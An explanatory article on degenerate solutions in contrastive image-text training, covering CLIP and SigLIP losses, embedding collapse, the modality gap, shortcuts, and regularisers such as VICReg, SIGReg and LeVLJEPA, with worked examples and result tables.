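# Degenerate solutions and objective gaming in contrastive image-text learning

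## What does contrastive image-text training ask for, and what would count as a degenerate solution?

Contrastive image-text training trains two neural networks, one for images and one for text, to give a picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers, and a picture and a caption from a different picture dissimilar ones. It needs no hand-made labels because people post pictures on the web with words beside them, and the pairing serves as the label. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP-style encoders are now used in image generators, search systems and language models that accept pictures.

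Training adjusts a pair of networks to lower a single number, the loss, but some ways of lowering it leave the resulting vectors nearly useless. A degenerate solution is a pair of networks that achieves a low loss without learning the representation its designers wanted.

A model like CLIP is a dual encoder. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries (512, say). Neither encoder has access to the other's input. Both scale their output to length one, so every embedding lies on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

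Training uses batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. An image and its own caption form a positive pair, and an image and any other caption in the batch form a negative pair. Each batch therefore has $N$ positives and $N^2-N$ negatives, which is more than a billion negatives at CLIP's batch size of 32,768. Nobody checks whether the negatives are real mismatches. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption that a caption is unrelated to every image but its own, and acknowledges that this assumption is usually noisy. If two photographs of golden retrievers are in the same batch, the caption of each counts as a mismatch for the other.

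### The two losses

CLIP uses a symmetric form of InfoNCE, a cross-entropy for picking the true partner out of the batch:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. In the first fraction, the numerator depends on the similarity between image $i$ and its own caption, and the denominator sums the same quantity over every caption in the batch. The fraction is a softmax, which gives the probability assigned to the right caption. Its negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The second fraction does the same for matching a caption to the images in the batch.

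The temperature $\tau$ divides every similarity before the exponential, so a small $\tau$ turns a slight difference in similarity into a large difference in probability. CLIP learns the temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01, because training otherwise became unstable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives CLIP's final temperature as 0.01, which is the lower limit.

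SigLIP, a later family of models from Google DeepMind, drops the contest among captions. Zhai and colleagues treat each of the $N^2$ combinations as a separate yes-or-no question, "do these two belong together?":

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\,\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ are partners and −1 if they are not. The scale $t$ corresponds to $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a trainable bias that sets how similar a pair must be to be classified as a match. Training starts with $t=10$ and $b=-10$. When similarities are near zero, these values give each pair an initial match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768 for a batch of that size. Without the bias, the far more numerous negatives dominate the first steps. In Zhai and colleagues'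 experiments, the sigmoid loss did clearly better than the softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the difference mostly vanished above that.

### A batch of three

Take three photographs, of a dog, a bridge and a cake, each with its caption, and set $\tau=0.1$. Suppose the encoders do well and produce these similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a bridge" | "a cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
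| bridge photo | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| cake photo | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Dividing by 0.1 turns the dog photo's row into 8, 5 and 5. The exponentials are 2981, 148.4 and 148.4, so the right caption gets 2981/3277.8 = 0.909 of the weight, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.095. Every other row and column gives the same figure, so the loss is 0.095.

Now suppose the image encoder maps the dog photo to the same point as the bridge photo, so that the dog photo's row becomes 0.5, 0.8, 0.5. The right caption's share for that photo falls to 148.4/3277.8 = 0.045, which gives a loss of 3.095. The bridge and cake photos still have a loss of 0.095 each, so the image-to-text average is 1.095. In the text-to-image direction, "a dog" is equally similar to all three photos (a share of 1/3 and a loss of 1.099), "a bridge" is equally similar to the dog and bridge photos and less similar to the cake photo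 (a share of 0.488 and a loss of 0.718), and "a cake" still has a loss of 0.095. The average is 0.637. The overall loss is the mean of the two directions, 0.866, about nine times what it was before.

So far the loss behaves as anyone would hope. But two further sums on the good table are less comforting.

Subtracting 0.5 from every entry, so that partners score 0.3 and strangers score 0, leaves the loss exactly the same, at 0.095, because the common factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so partners need not be close in any absolute sense.

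Lowering $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing any vectors reduces the loss from 0.095 to about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. In the batch with the misplaced dog, the same change raises the loss to 5.3. Once every image and caption scores higher with its true partner than with any other candidate, lowering the temperature can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without improving the embeddings.

The InfoNCE loss depends only on the $N\times N$ table of similarities and the temperature. Two models with the same table and temperature therefore get the same loss, even if they use different features of the images and texts.

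Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give a statistical reading of what the table should contain. They treat CLIP, given unlimited data, as an estimator of how much more likely an image and a text are to occur together than if they were independent. They prove that a dual encoder can in principle approximate any joint distribution of images and texts, so the architecture's capacity does not prevent a good estimate. But a good estimate of co-occurrence may still be a poor representation. Contrastive training also maximises a lower bound on mutual information (how much one member of a pair reveals about the other), and Stuart and Wolf cite work by Tschannen and colleagues in which maximising mutual information alone was not enough for good performance on later tasks.

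### Alignment and uniformity

The usual account of why the loss nevertheless works so well in practice comes from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They analysed a simpler case, in which one encoder $f$ handles both members of a pair (two crops of the same photograph, for example) and the temperature stays fixed. As the number of negatives $M$ goes to infinity, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

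$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $(x,y)$ is a positive pair and $x^-$ is an independent draw from the data. The first term is lowest exactly when partners receive identical vectors. This is alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided that some encoder can achieve this. This is uniformity, and its point is to preserve information, since inputs that land in the same place can no longer be told apart.

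Wang and Isola also defined a measure for each property. The alignment measure is the average of the distance between partners raised to a chosen power. The uniformity measure is the logarithm of the average of $e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$ over random pairs, where lower is better. It is 0 if all embeddings coincide, about −1.6 if they are spread evenly around a circle, and about −4 if they evenly cover a sphere in 512 dimensions. Wang and Isola point out that the average dot product, an obvious alternative, reaches its minimum for any arrangement whose mean is zero, so an encoder that sent half its inputs to the north pole and half to the south would get a perfect score. On standard image and text datasets, the two measures agreed strongly with performance on later tasks, and training on them directly worked about as well as the contrastive loss or better.

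CLIP does not meet the conditions of the theorem. Its temperature is trainable, its batches are finite, and, most importantly, its two encoders share no weights. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, explain why separate encoders matter. With a single encoder, the second term compares embeddings from the same function, and the only way to lower it is to spread them out. With two encoders, the denominators contain only image-text similarities, and moving all the images away from all the texts lowers those similarities without spreading out the images or the texts. No term in CLIP's loss compares an image with an image. Two photographs end up apart only because each has to match a different caption, and the loss does not specify how far apart they should be.

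### What the embeddings are for

People download a trained CLIP to use it for other tasks, and rarely care about its loss. Many want zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories without training on labelled examples of them. They write a caption for each category ("A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a crane."), embed the captions and images, and assign each image to the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. SigLIP models classify images the same way. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the standard practice as a softmax over the candidate classes, even though SigLIP training used separate yes-or-no questions. Others want retrieval, which means finding the picture that matches a sentence, or the reverse.

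The third use has grown quickly. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) observe in *LeVLJEPA* that developers increasingly take the image encoder alone, freeze it, and connect it to a language model that answers questions about pictures. The language model receives the patch tokens, one vector for each small square of the image, rather than the single vector that the loss compares with the caption. Contrastive training shapes the patch tokens only as a by-product.

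Neither formula includes any of these uses. Retrieval comes closest, because InfoNCE is in effect a retrieval test on a small random collection. Radford and colleagues liken each training step to a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example per class. The other uses rely on the hope that an encoder that can match captions at that scale must have learned most of what is in the pictures.

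The linear probe is a standard check on that hope. The tester freezes the encoder, collects embeddings for labelled images and fits a linear classifier to them. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings hold the information in a form that is easy to extract. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network because retraining can repair a poor representation and hide the failure. On most of their datasets, zero-shot accuracy fell 10 to 25 points short of the probe's, so the image embeddings held information that matching images to captions did not recover.

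The tests can also favor different models. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with the temperature starting at CLIP's usual 0.01 and again with it raised to 0.70. The low-temperature model ranked the right caption first for 75.8% of test images and reached 51.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but a linear probe for the objects in the photographs had a mean average precision of only 18 out of 100. At the high temperature the probe scored 70, while retrieval fell to 49.7% and zero-shot accuracy to 15.5%. The probe's low score at low temperature may be partly due to how it was trained, which was alongside the encoders, at a fixed learning rate, and on embeddings squeezed into a narrow range. Even so, neither model is clearly the better representation. Kuhn and colleagues found a similar split when they compared CLIP and SigLIP with their own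 method, which uses no negative pairs. Trained on 92 million pairs, the contrastive models did better at zero-shot classification, about the same on linear probes, and worse as frozen encoders for question answering.

"Degenerate" is therefore always relative to a use, and some of the failures below are worse for one user than for another.

### Four failures

In complete collapse, the crudest degenerate solution, every picture and caption gets the same embedding, so a search for "red bicycle" returns the whole collection in no particular order. Alignment is perfect, but uniformity is as bad as it can be. In the batch of three, all similarities equal 1, every share is 1/3 and the loss is $\log 3 = 1.099$, higher than with the misplaced dog. At CLIP's batch size it would be 10.4. The negatives keep the loss high, so anyone watching it would notice the collapse at once.

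Dimensional collapse is harder to spot because the embeddings still differ from one another, but they vary along only a few of the available directions. If a shop's 512-number embeddings varied only with the colour and size of the product, a red kettle and a red toaster of the same size would be neighbours, and no classifier trained on the embeddings could separate them. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR, a contrastive method for images alone, on ImageNet and measured how much its 128-dimensional embeddings varied along each independent direction. The variation had dropped to zero along a number of directions, despite the negatives.

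In the modality gap, image embeddings occupy one region of the sphere and text embeddings another. Someone who searches a mixed archive of photographs and articles for "cat" may then get articles about tax law ahead of any photograph of a cat, because the query is also text. Liang and colleagues averaged CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings over 5,000 COCO pairs and found the two centres 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius one. *BiCLIP* notes a gap in SigLIP as well. It is debatable whether the gap is a failure, since someone who only ranks photographs against a sentence may never notice it. Liang and colleagues did not propose a way to close it because they were not sure that closing it was desirable.

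A shortcut is an easily detected cue that matches the pairs in training but carries none of the content needed later. Suppose a museum prints each painting's accession number in the corner of its photograph and again in the caption. Encoders that read only the number match every pair. They even estimate co-occurrence correctly, because the number determines which caption goes with which picture in this collection. But they are useless on photographs without numbers. Shortcuts in web data are less obvious, and a test can miss them. Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit quirks of a test set it never trained on, but they add in a footnote that it can still exploit a spurious correlation shared by the training and test data.

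### Two causes

The loss itself may have bad optima, so that even a perfect optimiser with unlimited time could end at a degenerate solution, as with the museum's numbers. Or solutions with lower loss may exist, but training fails to reach them because of the initial weights or the path that gradient descent took. Researchers classify such outcomes as specification gaming, which means meeting a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The word "gaming" here does not imply that the networks or the training procedure have intentions.

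The two causes need different fixes. No amount of extra training will correct a bad optimum, so the loss or the data has to change. If training has merely stopped at a bad solution that isn't the optimum, a different starting point, architecture or schedule may be enough.

The same failure can come from the objective or from the optimisation. If a model is trained only for alignment, without negatives, complete collapse is an optimum because identical vectors bring the distance between partners to zero. Under InfoNCE, complete collapse is far from optimal, so a collapsed model would point to a problem in the optimisation. Jing and colleagues attribute one form of dimensional collapse to training dynamics. In linear networks with more than one layer, the directions that start small grow slowest, so the network drifts towards solutions that use few dimensions, although nothing in the loss favours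 them. As for bad optima, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) prove in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that, with trainable scale and bias, a wide range of arrangements brings the sigmoid loss to zero, and that partners do not coincide in most of them.

The cause of the modality gap is disputed. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) collects the rival explanations. Liang and colleagues hold that the gap exists at random initialisation and that the loss preserves it. Shi and colleagues (2023) blame insufficient training, which would mean that training stopped too early. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the differences in initialisation and data, still found a gap at the end of training, and attributed it to the contrastive loss itself.

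## When do embeddings collapse, and what prevents it?

A loss that rewards only alignment can be as simple as the average squared distance between each image's embedding and its caption's:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-y_i\|^2$$

Complete collapse brings this loss to exactly zero, and no encoders can do better.

Under InfoNCE, complete collapse is not even a local minimum. If all embeddings are identical, the loss is $\ln N$ for a batch of $N$ pairs at any temperature (10.4 for CLIP's batch size), which is no better than random guessing. Moving one image and its caption together, slightly away from the rest, makes them more similar to each other than to the other embeddings, so the loss falls below $\ln N$.

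In *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025) prove that the gradient of InfoNCE vanishes when all embeddings are identical or lie along one line, and they call this a local optimum. However, the lemma shows only that such points are stationary, and a small disturbance is enough to move the embeddings away from them. A training run could still land there by taking very large steps, as in the simulation by Li and colleagues described below.

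### How few dimensions are enough?

Negatives force the embeddings apart, but this may take only a small part of the space. For example, 8 image-caption pairs can be spaced evenly around a circle, with each image and its caption at the same point. Even if the embeddings have 512 entries, they then vary along only two dimensions. Neighbouring pairs are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.707. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the right caption scores 100 and its nearest rivals score 70.7, so each of these rivals gets about $e^{-29.3}$ of the right caption's weight. The loss is roughly $4\times10^{-13}$, so spreading the pairs over the other 510 dimensions would not measurably reduce it.

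The circle does eventually get crowded. With 360 pairs, neighbours are one degree apart, and the nearest wrong caption gets 98.5% as much weight as the right one. The loss is about 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely captions. This is still much lower than under complete collapse, which would give a loss of $\ln 360 \approx 5.9$.

On a circle, a full CLIP batch of 32,768 pairs would have a loss of about 7.2. Scattering the pairs at random over a sphere lowers the loss to 5.1 in three dimensions, about 1.8 in five, and below 0.005 in ten. So if partners coincide, about ten of the 512 dimensions are enough to bring the loss close to zero.

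This calculation is optimistic, because real encoders cannot place pairs freely and a photograph's embedding never exactly matches its caption's. The result also depends heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, ten dimensions would leave a loss of 4.3, creating a strong incentive to use more. CLIP's training lowers the temperature to its floor, which removes most of that incentive.

### How training ends up in few dimensions

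Low-dimensional solutions are good enough, but that does not explain why training finds them. Jing and colleagues trained a SimCLR model that lost some of its 128 dimensions. They give two mechanisms by which training can cause this loss and prove both for linear networks.

One comes from the way image-only methods make positive pairs. SimCLR distorts a photograph twice (by cropping it or changing its colours, for example) and treats the two versions as partners. Let the encoder be a single matrix $W$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, it changes as

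$$\dot W = WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images vary along each direction of the input, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how much two versions of the same image do. Both are weighted by the softmax shares. Along a direction where images differ more than versions, $X$ is positive and the weight grows. Where the distortion is larger, $X$ is negative and, if it stays fixed, the weight shrinks exponentially towards zero. If the distortions changed brightness more than brightness varied from photograph to photograph, for instance, the encoder would lose brightness. Jing and colleagues checked this with a 16-by-16 matrix, adding noise to 8 of the 16 input directions. Strong noise made singular values of the matrix vanish.

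This collapse is an expected result of alignment, since a feature that differs between the two members of a pair is a poor basis for matching them. An image and its caption differ even without artificial distortion, because the caption omits most of what the image shows. The same mechanism may well apply to CLIP, but Jing and colleagues did not study that case.

The other mechanism, the slow growth of weak directions in networks with more than one layer, operates even when distortions are mild. Once two layers have lined up with each other, the strength $\sigma_1$ of a direction in the first layer grows as

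$$\dot\sigma_1=\sigma_1\,\sigma_2^2\,(v^\top X v)$$

where $\sigma_2$ is the strength of the same direction in the second layer and $v$ is the matching input direction. The second layer follows the mirror-image equation. If both strengths equal $s$ and the last factor is 1, this becomes $\dot s=s^3$, so small directions grow very slowly. A direction that starts at 0.2 reaches 1 at time 12. By then a direction that started at 0.1 has only reached 0.115, and it needs until time 49.5 to catch up. The variance of the embeddings scales as $s^4$, so a ratio of 16 between the two directions has become a ratio of about 5,800.

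The slow direction may never catch up, because $X$ contains the softmax shares of the wrong candidates, and those shrink as the encoders get better at matching. When a few strong directions already separate the batch, as on the circle, $X$ is close to zero and all directions stop growing.

Jing and colleagues also found that SimCLR's representation collapsed when the model was trained without a projector, a small network between the representation that people keep and the embedding that enters the loss. With a projector, the representation kept its dimensions, so discarding the projector after training removes much of the damage.

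Negatives help prevent collapse but do not guarantee against it. Stuart and Wolf cite Ren and Li (2023), who analyzed two-modality training on data from a linear model and found that negatives evened out the strengths of the directions and helped avoid dimensional collapse.

#### Steps that are too large

Li and colleagues argue that repulsion, as well as the more commonly suspected attraction between partners, can cause collapse when the learning rate is so high that points overshoot. They simulated 50 random points in 50 dimensions moving under InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1, with partners already merged. The points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but collapsed onto a single line at a learning rate of 1.

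The explanation concerns the mean of the embeddings, which is zero when they are evenly spread. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on its length after one step, and that bound contains the factor $|1-2\eta/\tau|$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta=\tau/2$ the factor is zero and repulsion cancels the imbalance. At $\eta=1$ and $\tau=0.1$ it is 19. The points overshoot together, which crowds them on one side and makes their next gradients more alike. To keep the bound from growing, the learning rate has to lie within

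$$\frac{\tau}{2}\left(1\pm\frac{\sigma^2(1+n)}{2n}\right)$$

for $n$ negatives and a smallest embedding length of $\sigma$ before normalisation.

Li and colleagues' own simulation casts doubt on their claim that training outside this range inevitably collapses. With 49 negatives and vectors of length one, the range runs from about 0.024 to 0.076, and both learning rates that worked are outside it. A growing upper bound allows the mean to drift but does not force it to. The simulation also moved the embeddings directly, whereas a real learning rate applies to network weights, so $\tau/2$ is not a guide to setting CLIP's learning rate. The result does show that negatives cannot prevent collapse when the steps are far too large.

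Their remedy, CLOP, adds a term that pulls labelled examples towards a set of mutually perpendicular vectors, one per class. It needs class labels, which web captions do not supply. A remedy without labels comes from Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*. Their encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each image, draws an embedding from that distribution, and pays a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian:

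$$\frac{1}{2d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2-1-\log\sigma_k^2\big)$$

Samples from a standard Gaussian cover the sphere evenly when scaled to length one, so the penalty favours using all dimensions. Jeong and colleagues report less dimensional collapse with it on small image datasets. But the penalty has its own degenerate solution, because it is zero when every image gets $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, which makes the embedding noise that carries no information about the image. Only the InfoNCE term prevents the encoder from reaching this solution.

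### The sigmoid loss starts beside a trivial answer

SigLIP classifies each image-text combination as a match or not, which creates a difficulty at the start of training. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, only one in 32,768 combinations is a match, so an encoder can be right nearly every time by predicting "no match" regardless of the input.

The loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the error rate does. The best constant answer is a match probability of $1/N$ for every image-text pair, which gives a loss of $\ln N + 1$, or about 11.4, per image. A completely collapsed model can do no better, but a model that separates matching pairs from mismatched ones can approach zero. The sigmoid loss, like InfoNCE, therefore rules out complete collapse as an optimum.

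The problem arises in the first training steps, when similarities are near zero. Without a bias term, the model assigns every image-text pair a match probability of one half. The loss per image is then about 22,700, nearly all of it from negatives, and the combined push from an image's negatives is over 30,000 times the pull from its one matching text. Early training would therefore consist almost entirely of learning to classify pairs as non-matching.

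The bias starts training at this trivial constant answer. With the initial value of −10 that Zhai and colleagues chose, the loss per image is 11.5, within 0.1 of the loss for the best constant answer. The image's matching text contributes 10 of that, and all the negatives together contribute 1.5. The negatives' combined push is only about one and a half times the matching text's pull. From there, the model can lower the loss much further only by learning to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones.

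### Preventing collapse without negatives

Negatives have drawbacks. They work best in very large batches, and some are false, as when a photo of one golden retriever is treated as a mismatch for a caption describing another. Researchers who train on images alone have largely moved to methods that train the model to give two versions of an image similar embeddings and prevent collapse in other ways.

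VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, adds two penalties to the alignment loss. Let $s_k$ be the standard deviation of the $k$-th entry of the embedding across the batch, and $C_{kl}$ the covariance of entries $k$ and $l$:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\max(0,\,1-s_k),\qquad L_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq l}C_{kl}^2$$

The variance term prevents complete collapse, because identical embeddings have $s_k=0$ for every $k$ and incur the full penalty. The covariance term penalises embeddings that repeat one number 512 times, which the variance term alone would allow as long as that number varied from image to image.

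Barlow Twins, also from 2021, gets a similar effect from one matrix, which contains the correlation between every entry of one version's embedding and every entry of the other's. Training pushes this matrix towards the identity, with ones on the diagonal so that the two versions agree and zeros elsewhere so that no entry duplicates another. A constant embedding fails because its entries never vary and so cannot correlate with anything.

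Both methods constrain embedding coordinates only through pairwise statistics, which leaves some degenerate distributions unpenalized. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) gives the example of an X-shaped cloud, where the first coordinate is drawn from a standard Gaussian and the second is the same number with a random sign. Each coordinate has variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg's penalties vanish. Yet all the points lie on two crossing lines, and the second coordinate adds only a sign. Checking a few more moments (averages of higher powers) does not solve the problem, because Balestriero and LeCun prove that no finite number of moments determines a distribution, and higher moments make gradients unstable.

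A stop-gradient works differently. In BYOL, a small predictor attached to one network is trained to predict the embedding that a second network gives to another version of the same image. The second network is a slowly updated average of the first. Each training update treats the second network's output as a fixed target and sends no gradient through it. SimSiam later avoided collapse without the slow average, keeping only the predictor and the stop-gradient.

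The loss still has the trivial optimum, since constant embeddings and a constant predictor give zero error. The path that training takes protects against collapse, and Jing and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues (2021) that traces this protection to how the predictor lines up with the correlations among its inputs. They also cite reports of dimensional collapse in such methods, so the protection is partial. *Multi-Marginal Inverse Optimal Transport for Contrastive Learning via Explicit Anchor-Positive-Negative Coupling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares BYOL and VICReg with two new losses that use negatives, and reports that the new losses prevented dimensional collapse much more effectively on artificial clusters. This is weak evidence about photographs and captions, because the researchers were testing their own losses on simple data.

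### SIGReg, step by step

Balestriero and LeCun compare the search for such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They instead choose a distribution that the embeddings as a whole should follow, and penalise any departure from it. Their choice is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction.

Their argument for this shape assumes that nobody knows what the embeddings will be used for. They compare two sets of embeddings with the same information and total variance, one round and one stretched. A regularised linear probe always has a larger bias on the stretched set than on the round one for some task, namely one that depends on a squeezed direction. Without regularisation, the probe's coefficients also vary more from one training sample to the next on the stretched set. For two kinds of nonlinear probe, they prove that the Gaussian is the unique best choice under their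 assumptions.

Measuring the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg looks at one-dimensional shadows of it:

1. Take a batch of embeddings, without scaling them to length one.
2. Draw random directions, 256 by default, and fresh ones at every training step.
3. Project all the embeddings onto each direction $a$, which leaves one number per embedding.
4. Compute the empirical characteristic function of those numbers, $\hat\varphi(t)=\frac1N\sum_j e^{it\,a\cdot z_j}$, at 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5. This is a Fourier transform of the sample, and it reflects the whole shape of the distribution.
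5. Compare it with $e^{-t^2/2}$, the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, using the Epps–Pulley statistic: $N\int|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}|^2\,w(t)\,dt$, where $w$ gives less weight to large $t$.
6. Average over the directions, and add the result to the alignment loss with a weight $\lambda$.

The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies using one-dimensional projections, because two distributions are identical if all such projections match. The X-shaped cloud is perfectly Gaussian when projected onto either axis, but projecting it onto a diagonal puts half the points at zero, and the statistic jumps. Balestriero and LeCun hid such an X in two of 1,024 dimensions and moved 100 points to reduce SIGReg, using ten random directions per step. The X disappeared.

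Complete collapse is easy to detect. If all 256 embeddings in a batch equal zero, then $\hat\varphi(t)=1$ everywhere and the statistic is about 105. For true Gaussian samples, the statistic averages about 1.06 at any batch size.

Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that dimensional collapse is much harder to detect. They built batches of 256 embeddings, each with 64 entries, confined them to a subspace of fewer dimensions, and moved the points within it to make SIGReg as small as possible. A batch failed their test if its SIGReg value was larger than those of 95% of genuine Gaussian batches. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

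The reason is sampling noise. For Gaussian samples confined to $r$ of $d$ dimensions and rescaled to keep the total variance, the spread along a random direction is right on average but varies between directions, with variance $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$, or 0.010 for 48 dimensions out of 64. But the spread of 256 Gaussian numbers also varies by chance, with variance about $2/256=0.008$, so the signal is barely larger than the noise. Testing more directions does not help, because the noise depends on the number of embeddings. A batch of 1,024 cuts it to 0.002, and at that size the test rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

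This is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that 16 directions resampled at each step can outperform thousands of fixed ones. Resampling keeps any part of the space from going unchecked, but the batch still determines how noisy each check is.

Das and Chaudhari searched for batches that fool the test, and gradient descent does the same search whenever using fewer dimensions improves the alignment term. They also measured trained encoders. Throughout LeJEPA training, the effective dimensionality of the embeddings was much smaller than the number of dimensions available.

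Das and Chaudhari's replacement for SIGReg, PolarReg, checks the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between every two images in the batch. The angle check rejected all the confined batches that SIGReg accepted. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an early version of PolarReg reached 81.0% linear-probe accuracy, against 78.9% for SIGReg. Adding a penalty that made length and direction independent, as in a true Gaussian, lowered accuracy to 80.0%. They conclude that the round Gaussian is the wrong target because it is best only for guarding against the worst possible task, and real tasks have structure. The angle check also brings back something close to negatives, since it again compares each image with every other in the batch.

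### Image-text training without negatives

LeJEPA needs only an alignment loss and SIGReg, with no predictor or stop-gradient. While developing LeVLJEPA, Kuhn and colleagues tried the obvious extension to captions, replacing the two versions of an image with an image and its text, but it failed.

The experiment compared four objectives after 20,000 training steps: direct regression and a predictor-based method, each with and without SIGReg on the images and on the texts. Direct regression uses a squared-distance loss to pull each image embedding and its caption's embedding towards each other. The predictor-based method attaches a predictor to each encoder, one predicting the text embedding from the image embedding and the other doing the reverse, with a stop-gradient on both targets. Effective rank counts the dimensions that the embeddings use.

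| Objective | SIGReg | Effective rank, text | Effective rank, image | ImageNet zero-shot | ImageNet linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression | no | 25 | 3 | 0.52% | 0.18% |
| Direct regression | yes | 63 | 170 | 1.82% | 2.56% |
| Predictors, stop-gradient | no | 27 | 161 | 9.40% | 14.36% |
| Predictors, stop-gradient | yes | 358 | 477 | 25.24% | 27.51% |

Direct regression without SIGReg, which is the alignment-only loss from the start of this section, collapsed almost completely. The image embeddings had an effective rank of 3, and the linear probe scored 0.18%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

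The two middle rows are more informative because they show that embeddings can have a high rank and still be of little use. Direct regression with SIGReg and predictors without it produced image embeddings of similar rank, 170 and 161, but the probe scored only 2.56% on the first and 14.36% on the second. SIGReg had spread the embeddings over many dimensions, but those dimensions held almost no useful information about the images.

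Kuhn and colleagues attribute the failure to the symmetry of direct regression. Both encoders receive gradients from the same distance, so each moves towards what the other can match. A caption such as "a dog on a sofa" leaves out the breed, the pattern of the sofa and the light from the window. If the image embedding records these details, it cannot match the caption's embedding, so the loss pushes the image encoder to discard them. SIGReg pushes the embeddings to spread out, but it does not constrain what information they encode.

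A predictor relieves that conflict. The image embedding can keep the pattern of the sofa because the predictor can ignore it when predicting the caption's embedding. The stop-gradient stops the text encoder from drifting towards targets that are easy to predict, and SIGReg can shape each cloud of embeddings without a symmetric pull against it. The predictor needs some capacity for this. In a separate test, zero-shot accuracy fell to 7.4% with one hidden layer and was stable with two or more.

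SIGReg also needs enough weight. At $\lambda=0.001$ the full method broke down, with zero-shot accuracy below 1%, while values from 0.005 to 0.04 all worked. The comparison of objectives shows only one result for each, so direct regression might do better with a different weight. The 25.24% zero-shot accuracy is about twice what the same method reached in the main experiments on CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned images. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the two results are not comparable but do not explain the difference. The ordering of the four objectives is therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

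#### What the full method can and cannot do

On CC12M, with batches of 2,048, LeVLJEPA matched the contrastive losses. Its ImageNet zero-shot accuracy was 12.8%, against 12.4% for InfoNCE and 14.1% for the sigmoid loss, and all three scored between 31.8% and 31.9% on the linear probe. The larger experiment used 92 million pairs from Datacomp-L, a collection of web images, with the same image encoder for every method:

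| Test | InfoNCE | Sigmoid | LeVLJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 47.3% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Pet breeds, zero-shot | 69.0% | 77.3% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 65.8% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| ADE20K, labelling image regions (overlap score) | 20.9 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
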